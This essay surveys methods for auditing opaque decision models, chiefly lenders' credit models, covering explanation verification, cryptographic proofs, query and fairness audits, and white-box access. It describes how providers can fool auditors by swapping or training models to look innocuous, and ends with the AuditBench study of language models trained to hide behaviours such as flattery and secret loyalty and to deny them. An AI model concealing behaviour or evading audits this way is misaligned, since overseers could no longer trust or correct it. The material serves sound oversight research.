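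An applicant may instead want to know how her score would change if one input returned to its baseline value and everything else stayed the same. *Occlusion* measures that change. For x1, it gives 1 in the additive model and 2 in the product model. The two occlusion values for the product model add up to 4, but the score is 2, so occlusion is not complete. Completeness is useful for dividing up a score, but the applicant doesn't need it to learn the effect of a change.

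A regulator that can run the model can often answer its question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs, and ask whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. They calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. In their experiments on tabular data, they estimated SHAP values using 100 baseline cases and 500 combinations of inputs, or about 50,000 runs for each case they explained.

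## Further checks that narrow what stays hidden

A lender usually computes its own attributions, so the applicant or regulator who receives them cannot tell whether they describe the model at all. One way to learn more about the model is to verify the attributions. Other checks don't rely on the report and instead examine the model, its results or how it was built. They detect different kinds of distortion and require very different amounts of access.

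### Explanations that the agent supplies

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as a company debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue. The bank would like an explanation that nobody can contest, and it can get one without lying by choosing the explanation method, settings, reference data and, among several equally accurate models, the model itself. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP attributions could differ even when both gave a patient the same prediction. On a German credit dataset, a common type of black-box model had more than 100 *counterfactual explanations* for each person, meaning changes to the inputs that would have reversed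 the decision. Researchers have also built models that discriminate while their explanations look harmless.

A regulator can remove some of this freedom by prescribing the method, settings and baseline, but it then has to check whether the lender used them.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether applicants could find out if their explanations match the model by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive. They treat an explanation for a case x as a region R around x and a simple rule g that should match the model inside R. The *local loss* is the share of cases in R where g and the model disagree. The *explainability loss* is the share of all cases whose local loss is at least a threshold γ. For example, an explainability loss of 0.05 with γ = 0.1 means that 5% of the explanations are wrong about at least a tenth of the cases in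 their regions.

Applicants can test an explanation only if some of them fall inside its region. The *locality* λ is the share of the population in the smallest region the explainer uses. If every region contains 1% of the population, about 100 of 10,000 applicants will fall in each. If a region contains one person in a million, probably none of the 10,000 will fall in it.

The paper's lower bound makes this precise. Let ε be the larger of two error tolerances, one for the threshold γ (ε₁) and one for the explainability loss itself (ε₂). For any auditing method, there is a model and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than

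c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the auditor therefore needs a number of cases roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The paper also describes a method that always succeeds, up to a chosen probability of failure, with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, leaving out constants and logarithms. With γ, ε₁ and ε₂ all at 0.1 and λ at 1%, this comes to about a million. Even fairly large regions can be expensive to audit.

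With many inputs, the regions can become extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model makes one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. Suppose an explanation for a point on the outer sphere applies a linear rule to a ball-shaped region. A flat boundary can follow a curved one only over a small patch, so the explanation must either be wrong about at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that limit is one case in 1.2 billion.

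Auditing may be easier on real data than in this example. However, the paper argues that LIME and gradient methods also have tiny regions when applied to images, though it does not measure them. The framework does not cover Shapley values because they do not come with a region. The auditor in these theorems sees only randomly drawn cases, but a regulator that can submit its own cases could place 740 realistic ones in a single region and estimate the local loss there to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

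A regression report is much easier to verify because it covers the whole population, so every case helps check it. A regulator with a random sample of cases and their scores can rerun the regression.

### Proving that a report is genuine

Cryptography can replace the statistical check. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for a lender that wants to keep its model secret.

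1. Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes a *commitment*, a string of characters that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The lender cannot later find other weights that fit the same string.
2. An applicant sends her data and a random number. The lender combines her number with one it committed to earlier and uses the result to generate the altered cases that LIME needs. Neither side can steer which cases come out.
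3. The lender returns a decision, an explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*. The proof shows that the prescribed method, applied to the committed weights, produces this explanation, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.
4. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

The researchers tested the system on small neural networks, with two layers of 16 units and between 14 and 23 inputs. With 300 altered cases for each explanation, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and took up 13 kilobytes. The lender also had to round the weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The time, storage and loss of accuracy seem acceptable for loan applications, but the experiments do not show what a much larger model would require.

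*ExpProof* prevents two kinds of fraud: explaining one model while using another, and changing the model after an audit. It also weakens the argument that trade secrecy rules out verification. But the paper acknowledges that the system cannot stop a lender from training a model to give innocuous explanations alongside biased predictions.

The lender could commit to either model A or model B from the first lending example and supply a valid proof of the same regression report. The proof prevents the lender from forging coefficients, which Blattner and colleagues already assume cannot happen in their game, but the lender can still use any distortion that the report doesn't reveal.

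A regulator with a specific concern could ask for a proof that addresses that concern directly. The *ExpProof* paper cites earlier systems that prove the fairness or accuracy of a confidential model. For example, if the regulator cares about the gap in average scores on a particular test population, the lender could prove the size of that gap.

### Querying the model

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations become useless once an examiner can query the model. Even the simplest check of whether an explanation fits the model requires queries, and an examiner who can make them may as well use them to test the model's decisions.

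How many queries this takes depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault affects a share ε of cases, n random cases all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To bring this down to δ, the regulator needs about

n = ln(1/δ) / ε

cases. For a fault that affects 0.1% of cases and a confidence of 95%, that is about 3,000. For a fault that affects one case in a million, it is about 3 million.

The formula gives the number of queries needed to include an affected case, but the regulator must also recognise the fault. A score of 0.70 looks ordinary even if the applicant should have received 0.55. The regulator needs either its own estimate of the right score or a test in which the fault is obvious.

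*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies a test of the second kind. An input is *sensitive* if changing it alone can change the decision. If two applications differ only in postcode but receive different decisions, the model must use postcodes, whatever the right decision was. If a share ε of pairs that differ only in postcode receive different decisions, random testing needs about ln(1/δ)/ε pairs to find one of them with probability at least 1 − δ.

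Explanations can greatly reduce this number. If the regulator knows that the model is linear, and the lender truthfully supplies the nearest case with the opposite decision, a single query is enough. For example, suppose the lender approves an applicant when 2 × income + savings is at least 10, in suitable units. For an applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2, the smallest change that leads to approval raises income by 0.8 and savings by 0.4. These changes are in the same 2:1 ratio as the weights. The postcode does not change, so its weight is zero.

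Other explanations help less reliably. An *anchor* is a box around a case within which the model nearly always makes the same decision. In the worst case, the auditor of a linear model learns no more from anchors than from the decisions alone, although in an experiment on income data, typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half. For decision trees, the lender can disclose the path a case takes through the tree. The auditor may then need as many queries as the tree has nodes, but the average number was far lower. The table shows some results for the inputs the researchers chose to audit, which were gender in the first two datasets and type of wilderness area in the third.

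| Dataset | Nodes in tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 552 | 9 | 299 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Bordt and colleagues' claim is too strong if the explanations are truthful, but much more convincing if they may be false, because verifying explanations can take more test cases than they save. To check an anchor's claimed accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the regulator could need about 18,400 cases. Random testing without explanations would need about 300 pairs to find a sensitivity that affects 1% of pairs. *XAudit* itself recommends random testing when the provider is likely to lie.

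The lender might also answer the regulator's queries with a different model from the one it uses for customers, and queries alone cannot reveal this. *XAudit* suggests having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. A commitment to the model, with a proof for each decision, would serve the same purpose. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses how vulnerable ordinary fairness audits are to this manipulation.

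### Keeping the model fixed after the audit

Measuring a gap between groups takes more queries than finding one faulty case. A regulator could need about 4,800 random cases from each group to estimate the difference in approval rates to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Halving that margin to 1 point would take four times as many cases.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask whether a regulator can do better by choosing its queries, and whether its estimate will stay accurate if the model later changes. They assume the company may switch to any model that gives the same answers to the queries already made. An audit is *manipulation-proof* if the estimated gap would remain accurate after any such switch.

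Random sampling does not guarantee this. Suppose one group consists of 10,000 equally common kinds of applicant, and the lender may treat each kind as it likes. The regulator queries 5,000 of these kinds at random, and the lender rejects them all. The regulator correctly concludes that the approval rate is close to zero. The lender can then start approving the other 5,000 kinds, which raises the rate to 50% without contradicting any of its earlier answers.

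The regulator can avoid this only by querying most of the kinds or by knowing more about the model. If it knows which class of models the lender uses, it can use each answer to rule out some members of the class and stop when all the remaining models have nearly the same gap. Yan and Zhang prove that one such procedure needs the fewest queries in the worst case of any deterministic method. Even approximating the number it needs is computationally intractable under standard assumptions, so they also provide a practical randomised version.

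Knowing the model's structure can also reduce the number of queries needed for the simpler task of measuring the current gap. For linear models whose inputs follow a normal distribution in each group, the number is roughly the smaller of d and 1/ε², where d is the number of inputs and ε is the permitted error. With 20 inputs and a permitted error of one percentage point, that is 20 queries instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The reduction disappears if the model has thousands of inputs or the regulator does not know its form.

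Later work has extended these results. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) estimates group fairness and other properties without first reconstructing the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that comparing several groups requires a minimum number of queries, no matter how the auditor chooses them and even if nobody manipulates the model.

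Requiring the lender to commit to a model before the audit, and to prove that later decisions come from it, solves the problem of switching with less effort, because random sampling is then enough. However, the lender would need a new audit for every update, and lenders may update their models often.

### Drawing the audit variables after submission

The regulator in Blattner and colleagues' game announces its demands before the lender builds the model. It could instead publish a long list of possible variables and draw the regression's variables from that list only after the lender has committed to a model.

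Suppose the list contains K uncorrelated variables, the lender has distorted its treatment of m of them, and the regulator draws k. The chance of drawing at least one distorted variable is

q = 1 − C(K − m, k) / C(K, k),

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables out of K. With 500 variables on the list and five in the regression, q is 41% if the lender has distorted 50 variables and only 1% if it has distorted one.

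Even a modest chance of detection can deter a lender that would lose the right to use its model. Let an honest model be worth V to the lender, a distorted one V + G and a rejected one nothing. The distortion pays only if (1 − q)(V + G) exceeds V, or equivalently if

G > qV / (1 − q).

When q is 41%, the distortion has to add at least 70% to the value of the model. When q is 1%, adding 1% is enough. A random draw therefore defends well against many small distortions but poorly against a single valuable one, like the one involving HELOCs. The regulator should always include the variables it already suspects and draw only the others at random.

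The regulator could also combine all 500 variables into one index, giving each a plus or minus sign at random after the lender has committed. A distortion of any single variable would then change the coefficient on the index, but only slightly. If the index and each variable have a standard deviation of 1, a covariance of 0.03 between the scores and one variable becomes a covariance of 0.0013 between the scores and the index. With a standard deviation of 0.2 in the scores, the regulator would need about 89,000 cases for this to reach two standard errors. The check can work if the lender computes the coefficient on millions of customers, but a regulator with that many individual scores could test all 500 variables one by one instead.

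Neither version detects a distortion that is uncorrelated with everything on the list, such as the interaction between HELOCs and past defaults if the list contains only single inputs.

### Auditing realised outcomes

A regulator can also wait and compare the model's predictions with what happens. This check needs only the scores and the outcomes, not access to the model, and the agent can't easily manipulate a default that has already occurred.

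The check is powerful when the error is large relative to the prediction. Among the safest quarter of German model-based loans, banks predicted a default rate of 0.06%, and the actual rate was 0.53%. Suppose a supervisor sees 1,000 such loans and investigates the model if three or more default within a year. If defaults are independent, the supervisor would investigate an accurate model about 2% of the time and a model as biased as the German ones about 90% of the time.

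Smaller errors are much harder to detect. The supervisor needs about 5,200 independent loans to have an 80% chance of detecting that the true default rate is 2.5% rather than the predicted 2.0%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Loan defaults are not independent, though, because a recession affects many borrowers at once. Suppose the economy moves the default rate up or down by one percentage point in a typical year. The supervisor then could not detect a bias of half a point from a single year's loans, however many there were, and would need about 25 years of data. Comparing different loans from the same year, as Behn and colleagues did, reduces the problem.

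The credit-scoring model in Blattner and colleagues' experiment predicted default over 24 months, so a full check against actual repayment would take two years of lending. The repayment data would also leave out rejected applicants. If a lender wrongly rejects first-time borrowers, it never learns that they would have repaid. It could find out by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

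An outcome audit has a more basic limitation when the parties disagree about the target, because it tests a model only against the conditions that occurred. In the dispute over HELOCs, several good years would make the lender's model look accurate and the regulator's preferred model look wrong.

### Inspecting the training data and process

Some distortions are easier to see in how the agent built the model than in the model's scores. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use the term *outside-the-box access* for access to this kind of information, which can include code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

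Such access would have revealed the problem with the health-care algorithm almost immediately, because the training data recorded costs as the outcome to predict. A table of borrowers' credit histories would show that a lender's training data contain no first-time borrowers. The code can also expose deliberate manipulation. According to *ExpProof*, developers who train a model to give misleading explanations usually do so by adding a term to the formula that training minimises, and an examiner can look for that term.

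Subtler choices are harder to challenge. Bordt and colleagues ask how an examiner with the full source code and training data could object to a particular network design if the model predicts well on the developer's data. Many designs are defensible, and they can lead to different explanations. Banks' choices of simulation method and holding period raise the same difficulty. The examiner can retrain the model with other settings and see how much the results change, but this takes time, expertise and computing power.

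She also needs evidence that the disclosed data and code produced the model in use. Retraining may be enough for a small model, if she can reproduce the random elements. For other models, cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs of training, which could show that a committed model came from a committed dataset and procedure, but not that the dataset was a good choice.

Process audits may also change what agents do. In Leitner and Yilmaz's example, a bank that must disclose every model it builds may build fewer. Similarly, a developer that must hand over its internal test results could run fewer tests, unless the regulator requires them.

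### Access to the inside of the model

Casper and colleagues distinguish *black-box* access, which lets an auditor only submit inputs and observe outputs, from *white-box* access to the model's weights and internal calculations. *Grey-box* access falls between them and gives the auditor some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output.

Queries are insufficient for an audit because a system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors depend on their own ideas about which to try. Queries are also unreliable for finding rare failures, such as a *backdoor* that activates only on a particular signal. And they don't let an auditor examine the parts of a system separately, so a filter on the outputs could conceal what the underlying model does.

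With white-box access, the regulator can compute scores itself instead of trusting the lender's answers. It can also use the model's gradients to search for cases where the model behaves badly. This search may find a one-in-a-million fault with far fewer than 3 million queries. But it can also end without reaching a fault that exists, so finding nothing does not guarantee that the model is sound.

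Developers have resisted this kind of access. While lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest letting auditors run any procedure on the model without being able to copy it, or having them work in secure facilities under legal obligations.

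*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence of how the system behaves and carries fewer risks than stronger access. That is a reason to start with black-box access, but the paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Queries are enough for a principal that only wants to measure a gap between groups, but a principal searching for an unknown fault has a stronger reason to ask for the weights.

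An experiment with language models gives some evidence on how much the weights help in such a search. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, being secretly loyal to a country or opposing the regulation of AI. They instilled each behaviour using either example conversations or fictional documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

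The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which did not know the behaviour in advance. It could chat with the target model and, in most versions of the experiment, use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows some of the overall success rates.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
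| Many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the target to write as the user | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the target's answer must continue | 51.6% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. A second language model supplied the variety, and without it the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In their 2025 work on auditing, Marks and co-authors had introduced the method of having the target write as the user.

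White-box tools helped the auditor with some models. For models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on example conversations and given the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. Against models with the stronger training, tools that had helped on easier targets often made the auditor less successful.

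These results are consistent with Casper and colleagues' argument that white-box access makes more kinds of tests possible. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without improving the audit. The auditor sometimes used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a correct guess. A more capable auditor might do better with the same access.

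A regulator should also expect lower success rates than these. The auditor could make nine wrong guesses out of ten and still succeed, while a regulator would have to work out which guess was right. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment does not measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none. Even if there were no false reports, a failed search would be weak evidence of safety. If one model in ten had a hidden behaviour and the best tool found 58% of them, a search that found nothing would lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 4.5%.
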